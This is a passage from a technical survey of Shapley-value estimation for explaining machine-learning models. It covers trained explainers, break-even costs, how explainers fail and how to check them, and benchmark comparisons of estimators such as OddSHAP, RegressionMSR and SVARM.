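
Noise has a different cost, which is slower learning. For a linear model trained in small random steps, they prove that the excess loss after t steps is at most

$$\frac{a + c\,V}{t+1}$$

where V is the variance of the labels, with more weight on inputs of large magnitude, and a and c depend on the data. When V dominates, labels from half as many orderings need twice as many steps, so the total number of orderings stays the same. The term a favours many rough labels over a few good ones. Covert and colleagues expect noise to slow neural networks too, but they leave the best balance between the number and the quality of labels open.

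The argument about averages also assumes unlimited labels. With one stored label per input, a large network could memorise the noise. To guard against this, the researchers chose the version of the network with the lowest loss on separate validation images. The labels for those images can be just as noisy, because the noise raises every version's expected loss by the same amount.

### How accurate the networks were

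The main experiment used Imagenette, with each image divided into 196 patches. The training set had 9,469 images, and the network had the same design as ViT Shapley's explainer. The reference values came from KernelSHAP with a million samples for each of 100 images.

When trained on labels from 512 KernelSHAP samples per image, the network had about the same squared error as KernelSHAP run for 20,000 samples, roughly 40 times as many. Across the label qualities tested, the networks were as accurate as KernelSHAP runs of 10,000 to 40,000 samples. Labels from permutation sampling gave similar results.

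Another comparison gave both methods the same total computation, including training. The first spent 2,440 samples on each image, the SHAP package's default for 196 features. The second spent 2,257 samples on each image's training label and the rest on training a network for up to 50 passes through the data. Each pass took as much computation as 3.65 samples per image, so 50 passes took about 183. Training gave the lower error for every dataset size from 250 to about 10,000 images, with larger gains for larger datasets. Someone who has already sampled explanations for a whole archive can therefore improve them with little extra computation by fitting a network to them.

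FastSHAP reached similar accuracy for the same total computation, and was slightly ahead at the largest budget. The advantage of training on sampled labels is mainly practical, since it uses an ordinary regression loss and works with any unbiased sampler.

Results with a third source of labels, SGD-Shapley, confirmed the warning about bias. SGD-Shapley solves the KernelSHAP regression with gradient steps, and earlier work had found it noticeably biased. Its estimates often had the lowest squared error of the three samplers, but the network trained on them was less accurate than the estimates themselves on all four measures.

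### SimSHAP and an explainer for text

SimSHAP, the method of Zhang and colleagues, computes new labels at every training step instead of storing them. It draws M coalitions with probabilities proportional to the regression weights μ and sets

$$\tilde\phi_i = \frac{v(N)-v(\varnothing)}{d} + \frac{\gamma}{M}\sum_{k=1}^{M} c_i(S_k)\,v(S_k)$$

where c_i(S) is d − |S| if player i is in S and −|S| if it is not, and γ is the sum of the weights μ over all coalitions. In the running game γ is 1, and the coalition {1, 2}, with a value of 12, gives the labels 17, 17 and −19. Over all six intermediate coalitions, the labels average 8, 6 and 1.

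Such labels are noisy because they depend on the size of v, as in maximum sample reuse. The variances of the three labels sum to 158 when the labels are estimated from one coalition, 50 from a coalition and its complement, and 36 from one ordering, which passes through two intermediate coalitions.

The researchers also show that FastSHAP and SimSHAP fit the same target but measure distance from it differently. FastSHAP measures errors in the sums over coalitions, while SimSHAP measures the error in each player's value. In the researchers' experience, this choice hardly affected performance.

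On census, news and bankruptcy data, SimSHAP was about as accurate as FastSHAP. It trained in 7.5 minutes on the census data, compared with FastSHAP's 11.1, and in 7.6 minutes on the news data, compared with 16.2. On CIFAR-10 it took 324 minutes, compared with 98, because it needed more masked images. SimSHAP doesn't normalise its outputs, which makes it slightly faster, but the values from an imperfectly trained network won't sum exactly to the right total.

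Small games may not need sampling. SimSHAP used 64 coalitions per input for 1,000 passes through the data, or 64,000 evaluations per training input. The census game has only 4,096 coalitions, so computing exact, noise-free labels for every training input would have taken about a sixteenth as many evaluations.

Yang (2026), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, applies the idea to text classification, training an explainer built on the language model BERT on sampled Shapley values. The paper uses Yelp reviews, labelled positive or negative, and MNLI, which contains sentence pairs labelled by whether the first sentence implies the second. The motive was that the ranking of words changed with the random seed, and more so for longer texts. Sampling 25 orderings of a 200-word review takes 5,025 evaluations, while a trained explainer needs one forward pass.

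The explainer learned efficiently even with a tenth of the training data, as measured by its rank correlation with SVS-25, a sampling method. SVS-25's own estimates are noisy, which tends to make the agreement look lower than it is. In a deletion test by Yang, the explainer was more faithful to the classifier than KernelSHAP with 200 samples, but less faithful than sampling that used more computation.

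### When training pays

Training is a fixed cost, and each explanation afterwards is nearly free. The number of explanations needed to recover the cost is

$$\text{break-even} = \frac{\text{evaluations used for training}}{\text{evaluations saved per explanation}}$$

Suppose a FastSHAP-style explainer trains on 10,000 inputs with 32 coalitions each for 100 passes. Training then takes 32 million evaluations. If the explainer replaces a sampler that uses 2,000 evaluations per input, it saves evaluations overall only after 16,000 explanations.

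The result depends heavily on the denominator, which should be the number of evaluations a good sampler needs to match the network's accuracy, not the number somebody happens to use now. The following figures are also illustrative:

| Training on 10,000 inputs | Evaluations | Break-even at 300 saved | At 2,000 saved | At 20,000 saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 new coalitions in each of 100 passes | 32 million | 106,667 | 16,000 | 1,600 |
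| One stored label from 512 coalitions | 5.12 million | 17,067 | 2,560 | 256 |

The first column of break-even numbers is realistic for tabular data, where sampling orderings in reversed pairs needed only 200 to 500 evaluations to match FastSHAP. The last column is closer to the image experiment of Covert and colleagues, but they compared against KernelSHAP, and the saving would be smaller against a better sampler.

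The numerator should also include training any masked-input surrogate, updating the explainer's weights and checking the result. For the image network, 50 passes would add the computation of about 1.8 million evaluations to the second row. For a credit model made of small decision trees, an evaluation is so fast that updating the explainer could take the most time, so comparing minutes or money makes more sense.

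Explanations of the training inputs count towards the break-even number if somebody needs them, but explanations made after the model has been replaced do not. A bank that explains 5,000 decisions a quarter and updates its model every quarter would never reach the break-even number of 16,000. It might still train an explainer if an analyst needs each answer within milliseconds, even though training would take more computation than it saves.

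### How trained explainers fail

There is little evidence on how well trained explainers handle unfamiliar inputs. Covert and colleagues found that the gains largely carried over to images outside the training set, but those images came from the same dataset. For a bank that trains its explainer on consumer loans, this is some evidence about how the explainer would handle new consumer borrowers. It doesn't show what would happen if the bank started lending to businesses.

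After the explained model is updated, an explainer trained on the old version still explains that version, and the error is easy to miss. Suppose an update to the running game moves the joint effect of 6 from players 1 and 2 to players 1 and 3. The exact values change from 8, 6 and 1 to 8, 3 and 4, but the old explainer still returns 8, 6 and 1. Both sets sum to 15, so an efficiency check doesn't detect the error. The experiments on SimSHAP and stochastic amortization kept the explained model fixed, so they don't measure how fast this error grows. Retraining from the old explainer's weights would probably be faster than starting from scratch, since initialising with a pretrained network made training faster and more stable in the image experiments.

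Training on squared error also tends to make the network smooth over rare effects. If a feature has a Shapley value of 0.10 for one applicant in 100 and zero for the rest, a network that always returns zero has a root-mean-square error of only 0.01, even though it misses the feature's entire effect for that one applicant.

Covert and colleagues saw something similar when they trained a network on Banzhaf values. The network's squared error fell below that of the labels, but the ranking of patches within each image got worse. A few images had much larger values and dominated the loss, so the network could achieve a low loss while predicting values near zero for the rest. Scaling every label to the same length improved the rankings but biased the labels. Shapley values varied less in size between images, partly because of the efficiency property. They could vary more in a credit model whose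 predictions are mostly close to the average.

The network's output has no error bar either. Running the network again gives the same values, and training several networks with different seeds only measures the variation from training. If they all smooth out the same rare effect, they will all give similar, wrong values.

### Amortized explanations in front of analysts

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues measured how often such errors affect the top of the ranking. They trained networks for eight definitions of the Shapley value on five datasets, with two models for each, using four coalitions per input in each pass through the data. They then compared the networks' rankings with those from long KernelSHAP runs for the same definition.

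The table's first column of numbers gives the share of cases in which the network and the reference agreed on the most important feature. The other two columns give odds ratios for confidence and clarity, based on reviews by 37 participants, five of them professional fraud analysts. A confidence ratio above 1 means that reviewers felt more certain than without an explanation, and a clarity ratio above 1 means that they found the explanation clearer than average.

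| How hidden features are filled | Same top feature | Confidence | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 0.90 | 1.20 | 0.57 |
| Column averages | 0.83 | 1.49 | 1.17 |
| Uniform random values | 0.86 | 1.02 | 0.79 |
| Background rows (marginal) | 0.80 | 1.11 | 1.18 |
| Each column drawn separately | 0.82 | 1.20 | 1.52 |
| Rows similar to the case (conditional) | 0.63 | 1.58 | 1.23 |
| Altered cases that reach a target output | 0.53 | 1.55 | 1.25 |
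| Rows with outputs in a chosen range | 0.90 | 1.30 | 0.68 |

With the common marginal definition, the network ranked a different feature first in a fifth of the cases. Some of these are probably near ties, in which either answer is acceptable. The rest would be a serious problem for a lender that has to give applicants the main reasons for a refusal. Agreement on the top five features was higher for most definitions, but one dataset has only six features, so any two lists of five from it share at least four.

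The reviewers gave no sign of noticing the errors. Their confidence rose most with the two definitions whose networks most often missed the top feature, and the two definitions that the networks reproduced best were among the three rated least clear. The definitions differ in many other ways, so these results don't show that estimation errors raise confidence. All the explanations came from networks, so the study also can't show whether more accurate values would have led to better decisions.

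None of the standard automatic quality scores was positively associated with the reviewers' clarity or confidence ratings either, and reviewers tended to be less confident when explanations concentrated on fewer features. An operator therefore can't rely on users' reactions or on these scores to show that an explainer has become inaccurate.

### Checking a trained explainer

The most direct check compares the network with an unbiased sampler:

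1. Choose a few hundred inputs held out from training, and a few hundred from the most recent weeks.
2. Run permutation sampling on each, with the current model and the explainer's own value function, and record the standard errors.
3. Estimate the network's mean squared error as before, by subtracting the sampler's variance from the mean squared gap.
4. Compare the top-ranked features, counting a disagreement only if the sampled difference passes a significance test.

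If this gives a typical error of 0.008 on the held-out inputs but 0.014 on the recent ones, either the inputs or the model has changed, and the explainer needs retraining. If the subtraction gives a negative number, the sampler was too noisy to measure the network's error, and sampling more orderings will help.

The significance test in step 4 keeps the network from being penalized for the sampler's errors. If two features' values differ by 0.005 and their estimates have independent standard errors of 0.006, the sampler ranks them in the wrong order about 28% of the time.

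If the explainer was trained on a surrogate, the error measured in a second run on the original model, with the intended value function, also includes the surrogate's error.

For individual cases where accuracy matters, the network's output can serve as a starting point for sampling. If e is the network's typical error and s the sampler's standard error, the best weighted average of the two estimates is

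$$\frac{s^2\,\hat\phi^{\text{network}} + e^2\,\hat\phi^{\text{sampled}}}{e^2 + s^2}$$

If the network's typical error e is 0.008 and the sampling error is 0.006, the weighted average has a typical error of 0.0048, which sampling alone would need 56% more orderings to match. The network's estimate gets less weight as sampling continues. However, e is an average over many inputs and may be far too low for an unusual one. The explanation of a disputed loan refusal should therefore use only the sampled values and their standard errors.

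Subtracting the network's values from the game and sampling only the remainder, as one would with a proxy, helps estimators that depend on the size of v. In the running game, subtracting the exact values lowers the total variance of a one-coalition SimSHAP label from 158 to 87. The subtraction doesn't help permutation sampling, because a player's contribution changes by the same constant in every ordering, so its variance stays the same. It doesn't help KernelSHAP either, because that method's regression already fits a value for every player.

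## Choosing an estimator: what the comparisons found

About ten published estimators could approximate Shapley values for a model with 60 features on a budget of 6,000 evaluations per prediction. Most of the papers that introduced them report that the new method beats the older ones, but those results depend on the test games, budget and error measure that the researchers chose.

### How a comparison works

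Measuring an estimator's error requires exact Shapley values, which are usually out of reach for the games that need an estimator. Researchers get around this with three kinds of test game:

- **Small games.** With 16 players, 65,536 evaluations give the exact values. Muschalik and colleagues evaluated every coalition of many such games in advance and published the results, so anyone can test a new estimator without running a model.
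- **Tree ensembles.** TreeSHAP computes exact values for any number of features.
- **Artificial games.** These are sums of all-or-nothing effects with known exact values, like the running game.

The small games, trees and artificial games do not closely resemble an image network with 256 tiles. The small games have too few players, the trees have unusually simple interactions, and the artificial games have whatever interactions their designer put in.

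A long sampling run can replace the exact values as the reference, but its error then adds to every method's measured error. For example, permutation sampling with 100 times the tested budget has 1% of the squared error it has at the tested budget. With that run as the reference, no method can appear more than 100 times as accurate as permutation sampling, even if it is.

All the methods must also fill hidden features in the same way and measure the budget in the same unit, preferably evaluations.

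Tests on small games with large budgets can make regression methods look better than they would on larger games. LeverageSHAP draws coalitions without replacement, so its error reaches zero once it has drawn them all, while permutation sampling still has sampling error. With 60 players, no practical budget comes close to drawing every coalition.

### Error measures that disagree

The exact Shapley values in the running game are 8, 6 and 1. Suppose one estimator returns 6.9, 7.1 and 1, and another returns 10, 5 and 0. The first has a lower mean squared error (0.81, against 2 for the second), but only the second correctly ranks player 1 first. The second would therefore be more useful to someone who has to state the main reason for a refused loan, because they need the top-ranked feature to be right.

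*Top-k precision* measures this directly, as the share of the k features with the highest estimates whose true values are also among the k highest. In the example, the top-1 precision is 0 for the first estimator and 1 for the second, while the top-2 precision is 1 for both. Benchmarks often use k = 5, and the scores then depend on the number of players. Picking five features at random gives an average precision of 0.36 with 14 players and 0.05 with 101. Near ties also lower the score of accurate estimates, because a tiny error can swap the fifth and sixth features.

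Even with squared error, the ranking of the methods can depend on whether one compares mean or median error across predictions. Fumagalli and colleagues report both for a model with 101 features trained on crime statistics. RegressionMSR has the lower mean error (0.56, compared with 0.75 for LeverageSHAP), but LeverageSHAP has the lower median (0.27, compared with 0.36). LeverageSHAP is therefore more accurate on a typical prediction but makes larger errors on a few difficult ones.

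Running time can change the order again. If an evaluation takes t seconds and the estimator's own calculations take c seconds, then

$$\text{total time} = m\,t + c$$

Suppose one method reaches the required accuracy with 1,000 evaluations and 20 seconds of fitting, while another needs 10,000 evaluations and no fitting. At a millisecond per evaluation, the first takes 21 seconds and the second takes 10. At a tenth of a second per evaluation, the first takes 2 minutes and the second takes almost 17. They take the same time at about 2.2 milliseconds per evaluation.

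### Eleven methods on eight games

The OddSHAP paper has the most detailed recent comparison of estimators for single predictions. Fumagalli and colleagues explained 30 randomly chosen predictions from each of eight models. Two are neural networks with a fixed baseline, one for film reviews (DistilBERT) and one for images (a vision transformer). The other six are boosted trees with 50 background rows. The table gives the mean squared errors of four of the methods at about 100 evaluations per player. (The actual number varies from 74 to 115.)

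| Test game | Players | Evaluations | OddSHAP | RegressionMSR | LeverageSHAP | Permutation sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, film reviews | 14 | 1,440 | 4.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 7.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 6.2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Trees, real estate | 15 | 1,722 | 5.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 5.3 × 10⁻³ |
| Vision transformer, images | 16 | 1,705 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ |
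| Trees, breast cancer | 30 | 2,281 | 4.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Trees, synthetic data (IL60) | 60 | 5,521 | 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 9.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Trees, synthetic data (CG60) | 60 | 5,521 | 6.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 7.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Trees, health survey | 79 | 5,864 | 5.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 6.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.5 × 10⁻³ |
| Trees, crime | 101 | 11,126 | 0.13 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 2.7 |
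| **Average rank among all methods** | | | **1.50** | **2.62** | **3.25** | **5.62** |

The errors in the table are means over the 30 predictions, while the paper's charts show medians. With medians, the four average ranks become 1.38, 2.88, 3.38 and 5.62, so the order stays the same.

The paper averages ranks instead of errors because the models' outputs have different scales, but ranks don't show how large the differences are. The squared error of permutation sampling is inversely proportional to its budget, so the ratio of its squared error to another estimator's shows how many times as many evaluations it would need to match that estimator. To match OddSHAP, it would need 9 to 81 times as many on seven of the games and about 10,000 times as many on the real-estate model. For the film reviews the factor is about 13, which would be more evaluations than there are coalitions.

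LeverageSHAP, which fits only a linear function, has an error 3 to 16 times lower than permutation sampling. However, the paper does not make clear whether the permutation sampling it tested paired each ordering with its reverse. It cites the original method of Castro and colleagues, which draws orderings independently, but a chart caption describes the estimators as using paired sampling. If the orderings were independent, pairing them would probably have made the difference in error smaller.

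Eight games are also too few to show which of the top two methods is better. OddSHAP had a lower error than RegressionMSR on six of the eight. If each game were a coin toss between them, one of the two would win at least six games 29% of the time. OddSHAP beat LeverageSHAP and permutation sampling on all eight, which would happen by chance less than 1% of the time.

The researchers proposed the winning method, OddSHAP, themselves, which is a reason for caution. R. Teal Witter is an author of all four of the best-ranked methods: OddSHAP, RegressionMSR, and LeverageSHAP and PolySHAP, which tied for third. The closest competitors are therefore unlikely to have been badly implemented, but the choice of games and settings may still have favoured OddSHAP.

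All methods that use boosted trees ran with the same default settings. OddSHAP uses the trees only to choose which interactions to fit, and its accuracy hardly changed with the settings as long as the trees could be at least five levels deep. RegressionMSR subtracts the trees' predictions directly, so tuning can help it more, and Thies and colleagues found that tuning improves tree proxies.

Some average ranks also come from different sets of games. PolySHAP with interactions up to order three has the same average as LeverageSHAP, 3.25, but the paper ranks it on only the four smallest games. On those four, LeverageSHAP averages 3.75.

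Fumagalli and colleagues also measured accuracy against running time on a laptop, with each evaluation simulated to take between a millisecond and a second. Even at a millisecond, OddSHAP was the most accurate for a given total time, although its own calculations take about as long as RegressionMSR's and longer than those of LeverageSHAP or permutation sampling. In the IL60 game, for example, OddSHAP's 5,521 evaluations take 5.5 seconds at that speed. Permutation sampling would need 81 times as many, which would take seven and a half minutes, so OddSHAP would finish first even if its own calculations took several minutes.

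A millisecond per evaluation is realistic for an image classifier, since the one Mitchell and colleagues timed took about 1.6 milliseconds. Small models that process thousands of coalitions in one batch can take far less time per evaluation, and the simpler methods may then be faster.

### Why results on trees may not carry over

One method in the comparison, published by Zhou and colleagues in 2025, shows how misleading test games made from trees can be. It takes its coalitions from a *fractional factorial design*, a fixed plan from experimental statistics for measuring many effects with few trials. The number of evaluations grows with the square of the number of players, and the method assumes no interactions among five or more players.

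On the breast-cancer trees, this method had the lowest error, about 7 times lower than OddSHAP's and 170 times lower than permutation sampling's. On the two neural networks, its error was 2.6 times as large as permutation sampling's for the film reviews and 4.4 times as large for the images. It ranked 1st and 3rd on trees but 9th and 10th on neural networks, so its average rank of 5.75 doesn't reflect its performance on either type of model.

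Fumagalli and colleagues traced the difference to the order of the interactions. They wrote each value function as a sum of parity functions and added up the squared coefficients for each interaction order. For the trees, the sums were negligible beyond order five. DistilBERT and the vision transformer had substantial effects at higher orders, so the assumption behind the factorial design fails for them. The resulting error is a bias, so more evaluations would not remove it.

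Trees have this property by construction. A tree of depth six tests at most six features on the way to any leaf, so a sum of such trees has no interaction of order seven or higher, whereas a neural network has no such limit. The limit applies only to the raw sum of the trees' outputs, because converting the sum to a probability adds interactions of every order.

Correcting the factorial design for this bias reduced the error on the images from 5.3 × 10⁻⁴ to 6.8 × 10⁻⁵, but slightly increased it on the film reviews and made the method worse on most of the trees. For both neural networks, the mean, median and quartiles of the corrected version's error are identical, which suggests that each figure comes from a single prediction.

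The same bias probably exaggerates OddSHAP's advantage, though much less. Compared with LeverageSHAP, fitting interactions reduced the squared error on the two neural networks by a factor of only 1.7 for film reviews and 2.7 for images. The factor was between 4 and 16 on five of the six tree models and about 670 on the sixth, the real-estate model. The number of players doesn't explain this difference, because the real-estate model has 15 players and the networks have 14 and 16. RegressionMSR also had a lower mean error than OddSHAP on both networks.

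Someone explaining a neural network should therefore give more weight to the results for the two networks in the table than to the average rank, although those results may not hold for games with many more players.

### Other tasks have other winners

All eight games in the OddSHAP comparison explain single predictions. For the shapiq benchmark, Muschalik and colleagues tested the estimators in their package on 100 games, which also covered valuing training data, choosing members of an ensemble and explaining a model's uncertainty. They ran each estimator with many budgets and measured the mean squared error and top-5 precision.

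The best method depended strongly on the task. KernelSHAP and its relatives did best at explaining uncertainty and single predictions, while SVARM and its stratified extension SVARM-IQ did best at valuing data and selecting ensemble members. Permutation sampling, Owen's multilinear method and the unbiased version of KernelSHAP were moderately accurate overall.

Muschalik and colleagues attribute the success of the stratified methods to the effect of a coalition's size on its value. Suppose ten suppliers provide similar training data, and the model's accuracy is 50% with no supplier, 70% with one, 80% with two and so on. In permutation sampling, a supplier gets 20 percentage points for joining first and 10 for joining second, so its estimate depends on how often it comes early in the sampled orders. An estimator that averages coalitions of each size separately avoids this variation, because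 all coalitions of the same size have about the same value.

In an explanation of a model's prediction for one applicant, which features are visible matters more than how many there are. The data-valuation games also had more high-order interactions, which make KernelSHAP's linear fit less accurate.

SVARM is among the best methods for data valuation in the shapiq benchmark, but its average rank in the OddSHAP comparison is only 6.75. These results can both be right because the OddSHAP comparison has no data-valuation games.

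The 2024 shapiq benchmark doesn't include any of the four methods that ranked highest in the OddSHAP comparison. It is also not fully independent, because Patrick Kolpaczki, first author of the SVARM paper, and Fabian Fumagalli, first author of the OddSHAP paper, both worked on shapiq.

Thies and colleagues ran a larger comparison in 2026, with 54 datasets of tables, images, text, graphs and image–text pairs. Their own method, ProxySHAP, had the lowest error at both small and large budgets. However, the comparison mainly concerns interactions between players, and its authors include Fumagalli and Witter. Its most useful result for Shapley values is that adding a residual correction to a tree proxy reliably improved accuracy on 32 tabular datasets. This supports using RegressionMSR instead of an uncorrected proxy.

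There is less evidence from other groups. *OpenSV*, a benchmark from the ZJU-DIVER group, compares eleven algorithms on tasks from game theory, model explanation and data valuation. No algorithm was best on every task, which matches the shapiq results.

According to a machine-written summary in the DBScholar index, *Understanding the Black Box* (Gupte and Paparrizos, 2025) compared 17 estimation strategies and eight ways of filling hidden features on tabular data. The summary reports that methods designed for a particular type of model were faster and more accurate than general ones, which is plausible because TreeSHAP computes exact values. It also reports that sampling methods miss interactions, which is wrong if taken literally, because permutation sampling is unbiased whatever the interactions. This summary is too weak a basis for choosing an estimator.

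### Testing the candidates on one's own model

Because the results vary so much between models, it is worth running a small comparison on the model to be explained. A model with 60 features has too many coalitions for exact values, but one can turn it into smaller games:

1. Choose 20 inputs. For each, pick 12 features at random to be the players and keep the other 48 at their real values.
2. Evaluate all 4,096 coalitions of the 12 players, store the results and compute the exact Shapley values.
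3. Run every candidate many times on the stored results, with a budget of a few hundred coalitions. This requires no further model calls.
4. Compare the average squared errors of two candidates separately for each input, and count how often each one wins.

If one method wins on at least 15 of the 20 inputs, the difference is significant at the 5% level. The test takes 81,920 evaluations, about as many as 14 explanations with 6,000 evaluations each.

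The small games understate the interaction order. An effect that requires seven features appears as an effect of order three if four of them are among those that stay visible. A method that assumes few high-order interactions may therefore look better in this test than it would on all 60 features. Repeating the test with the other 48 features hidden shows whether the result depends on keeping them visible.

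### Which method to use

When choosing an estimator, the need for error bars can matter more than average rank. With 60 players and 6,000 evaluations, splitting the budget into ten OddSHAP runs leaves only 600 evaluations per run, too few to fit any interactions. The error bar would apply to a much cruder estimator than a single run with the full budget. With permutation sampling, the same 6,000 evaluations give 49 pairs of an ordering and its reverse, enough to estimate a standard error.

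Unbiased estimates also make better training labels for an explainer. When the goal is only to get as close as possible to the exact values for a single prediction, a small bias is acceptable if it comes with a much smaller variance.

In the table, "evidence" means published experiments compared the method with alternatives in a similar situation. "Reasoning" means the recommendation follows from the method's properties or from calculations of how much computation it needs.

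| Players | Cost of one evaluation | Inputs to explain | Error bars or unbiased estimates needed? | First choice | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any number, if the model is linear or a tree ensemble | Any | Any number | No, the values are exact | The exact algorithm for that model | Reasoning: the exactness is proven |
| Up to about 15 | Up to about 0.1 seconds | A few | No, the values are exact | All coalitions | Reasoning: at most 32,768 evaluations, or under an hour |
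| 16 to 100 | Low, with about 100 evaluations per player | Up to a few thousand | No | OddSHAP for tabular data, RegressionMSR for neural networks | Evidence: eight games, tested by the methods' own authors, with only two neural networks |
| 16 to 100 | Higher, with fewer than 10 evaluations per player | A few | No | RegressionMSR or LeverageSHAP | Evidence: the same eight games, with no clear winner |
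| 16 to 100 | Low | Up to a few thousand | Yes | Orderings paired with their reverses | Evidence for the accuracy: six tabular datasets. Reasoning for the error bars |
| More than 100 | Low | A few | Either | Group the players first, then use paired orderings | Reasoning. Sobol permutations did better on images, but only eight pictures support this |
| About 50 passages of a long prompt | High, charged by the token | A few | Either | Paired orderings, sent in sequence so that the cache can reuse the text | Reasoning: cost calculations only |
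| Up to 100 | Minutes to hours, because each evaluation trains a model | One game | No | ShaplEIG | Evidence: 15 games, tested by its own authors |
| Training examples or data suppliers | Low or moderate | One game | No | SVARM or its stratified versions | Evidence: the shapiq benchmark, which predates several newer methods |
| Any number | Low or moderate | More than the break-even number, with an unchanged model | Not for each explanation | A trained explainer, checked against permutation sampling | Evidence for the accuracy on familiar inputs. Reasoning for the break-even number |
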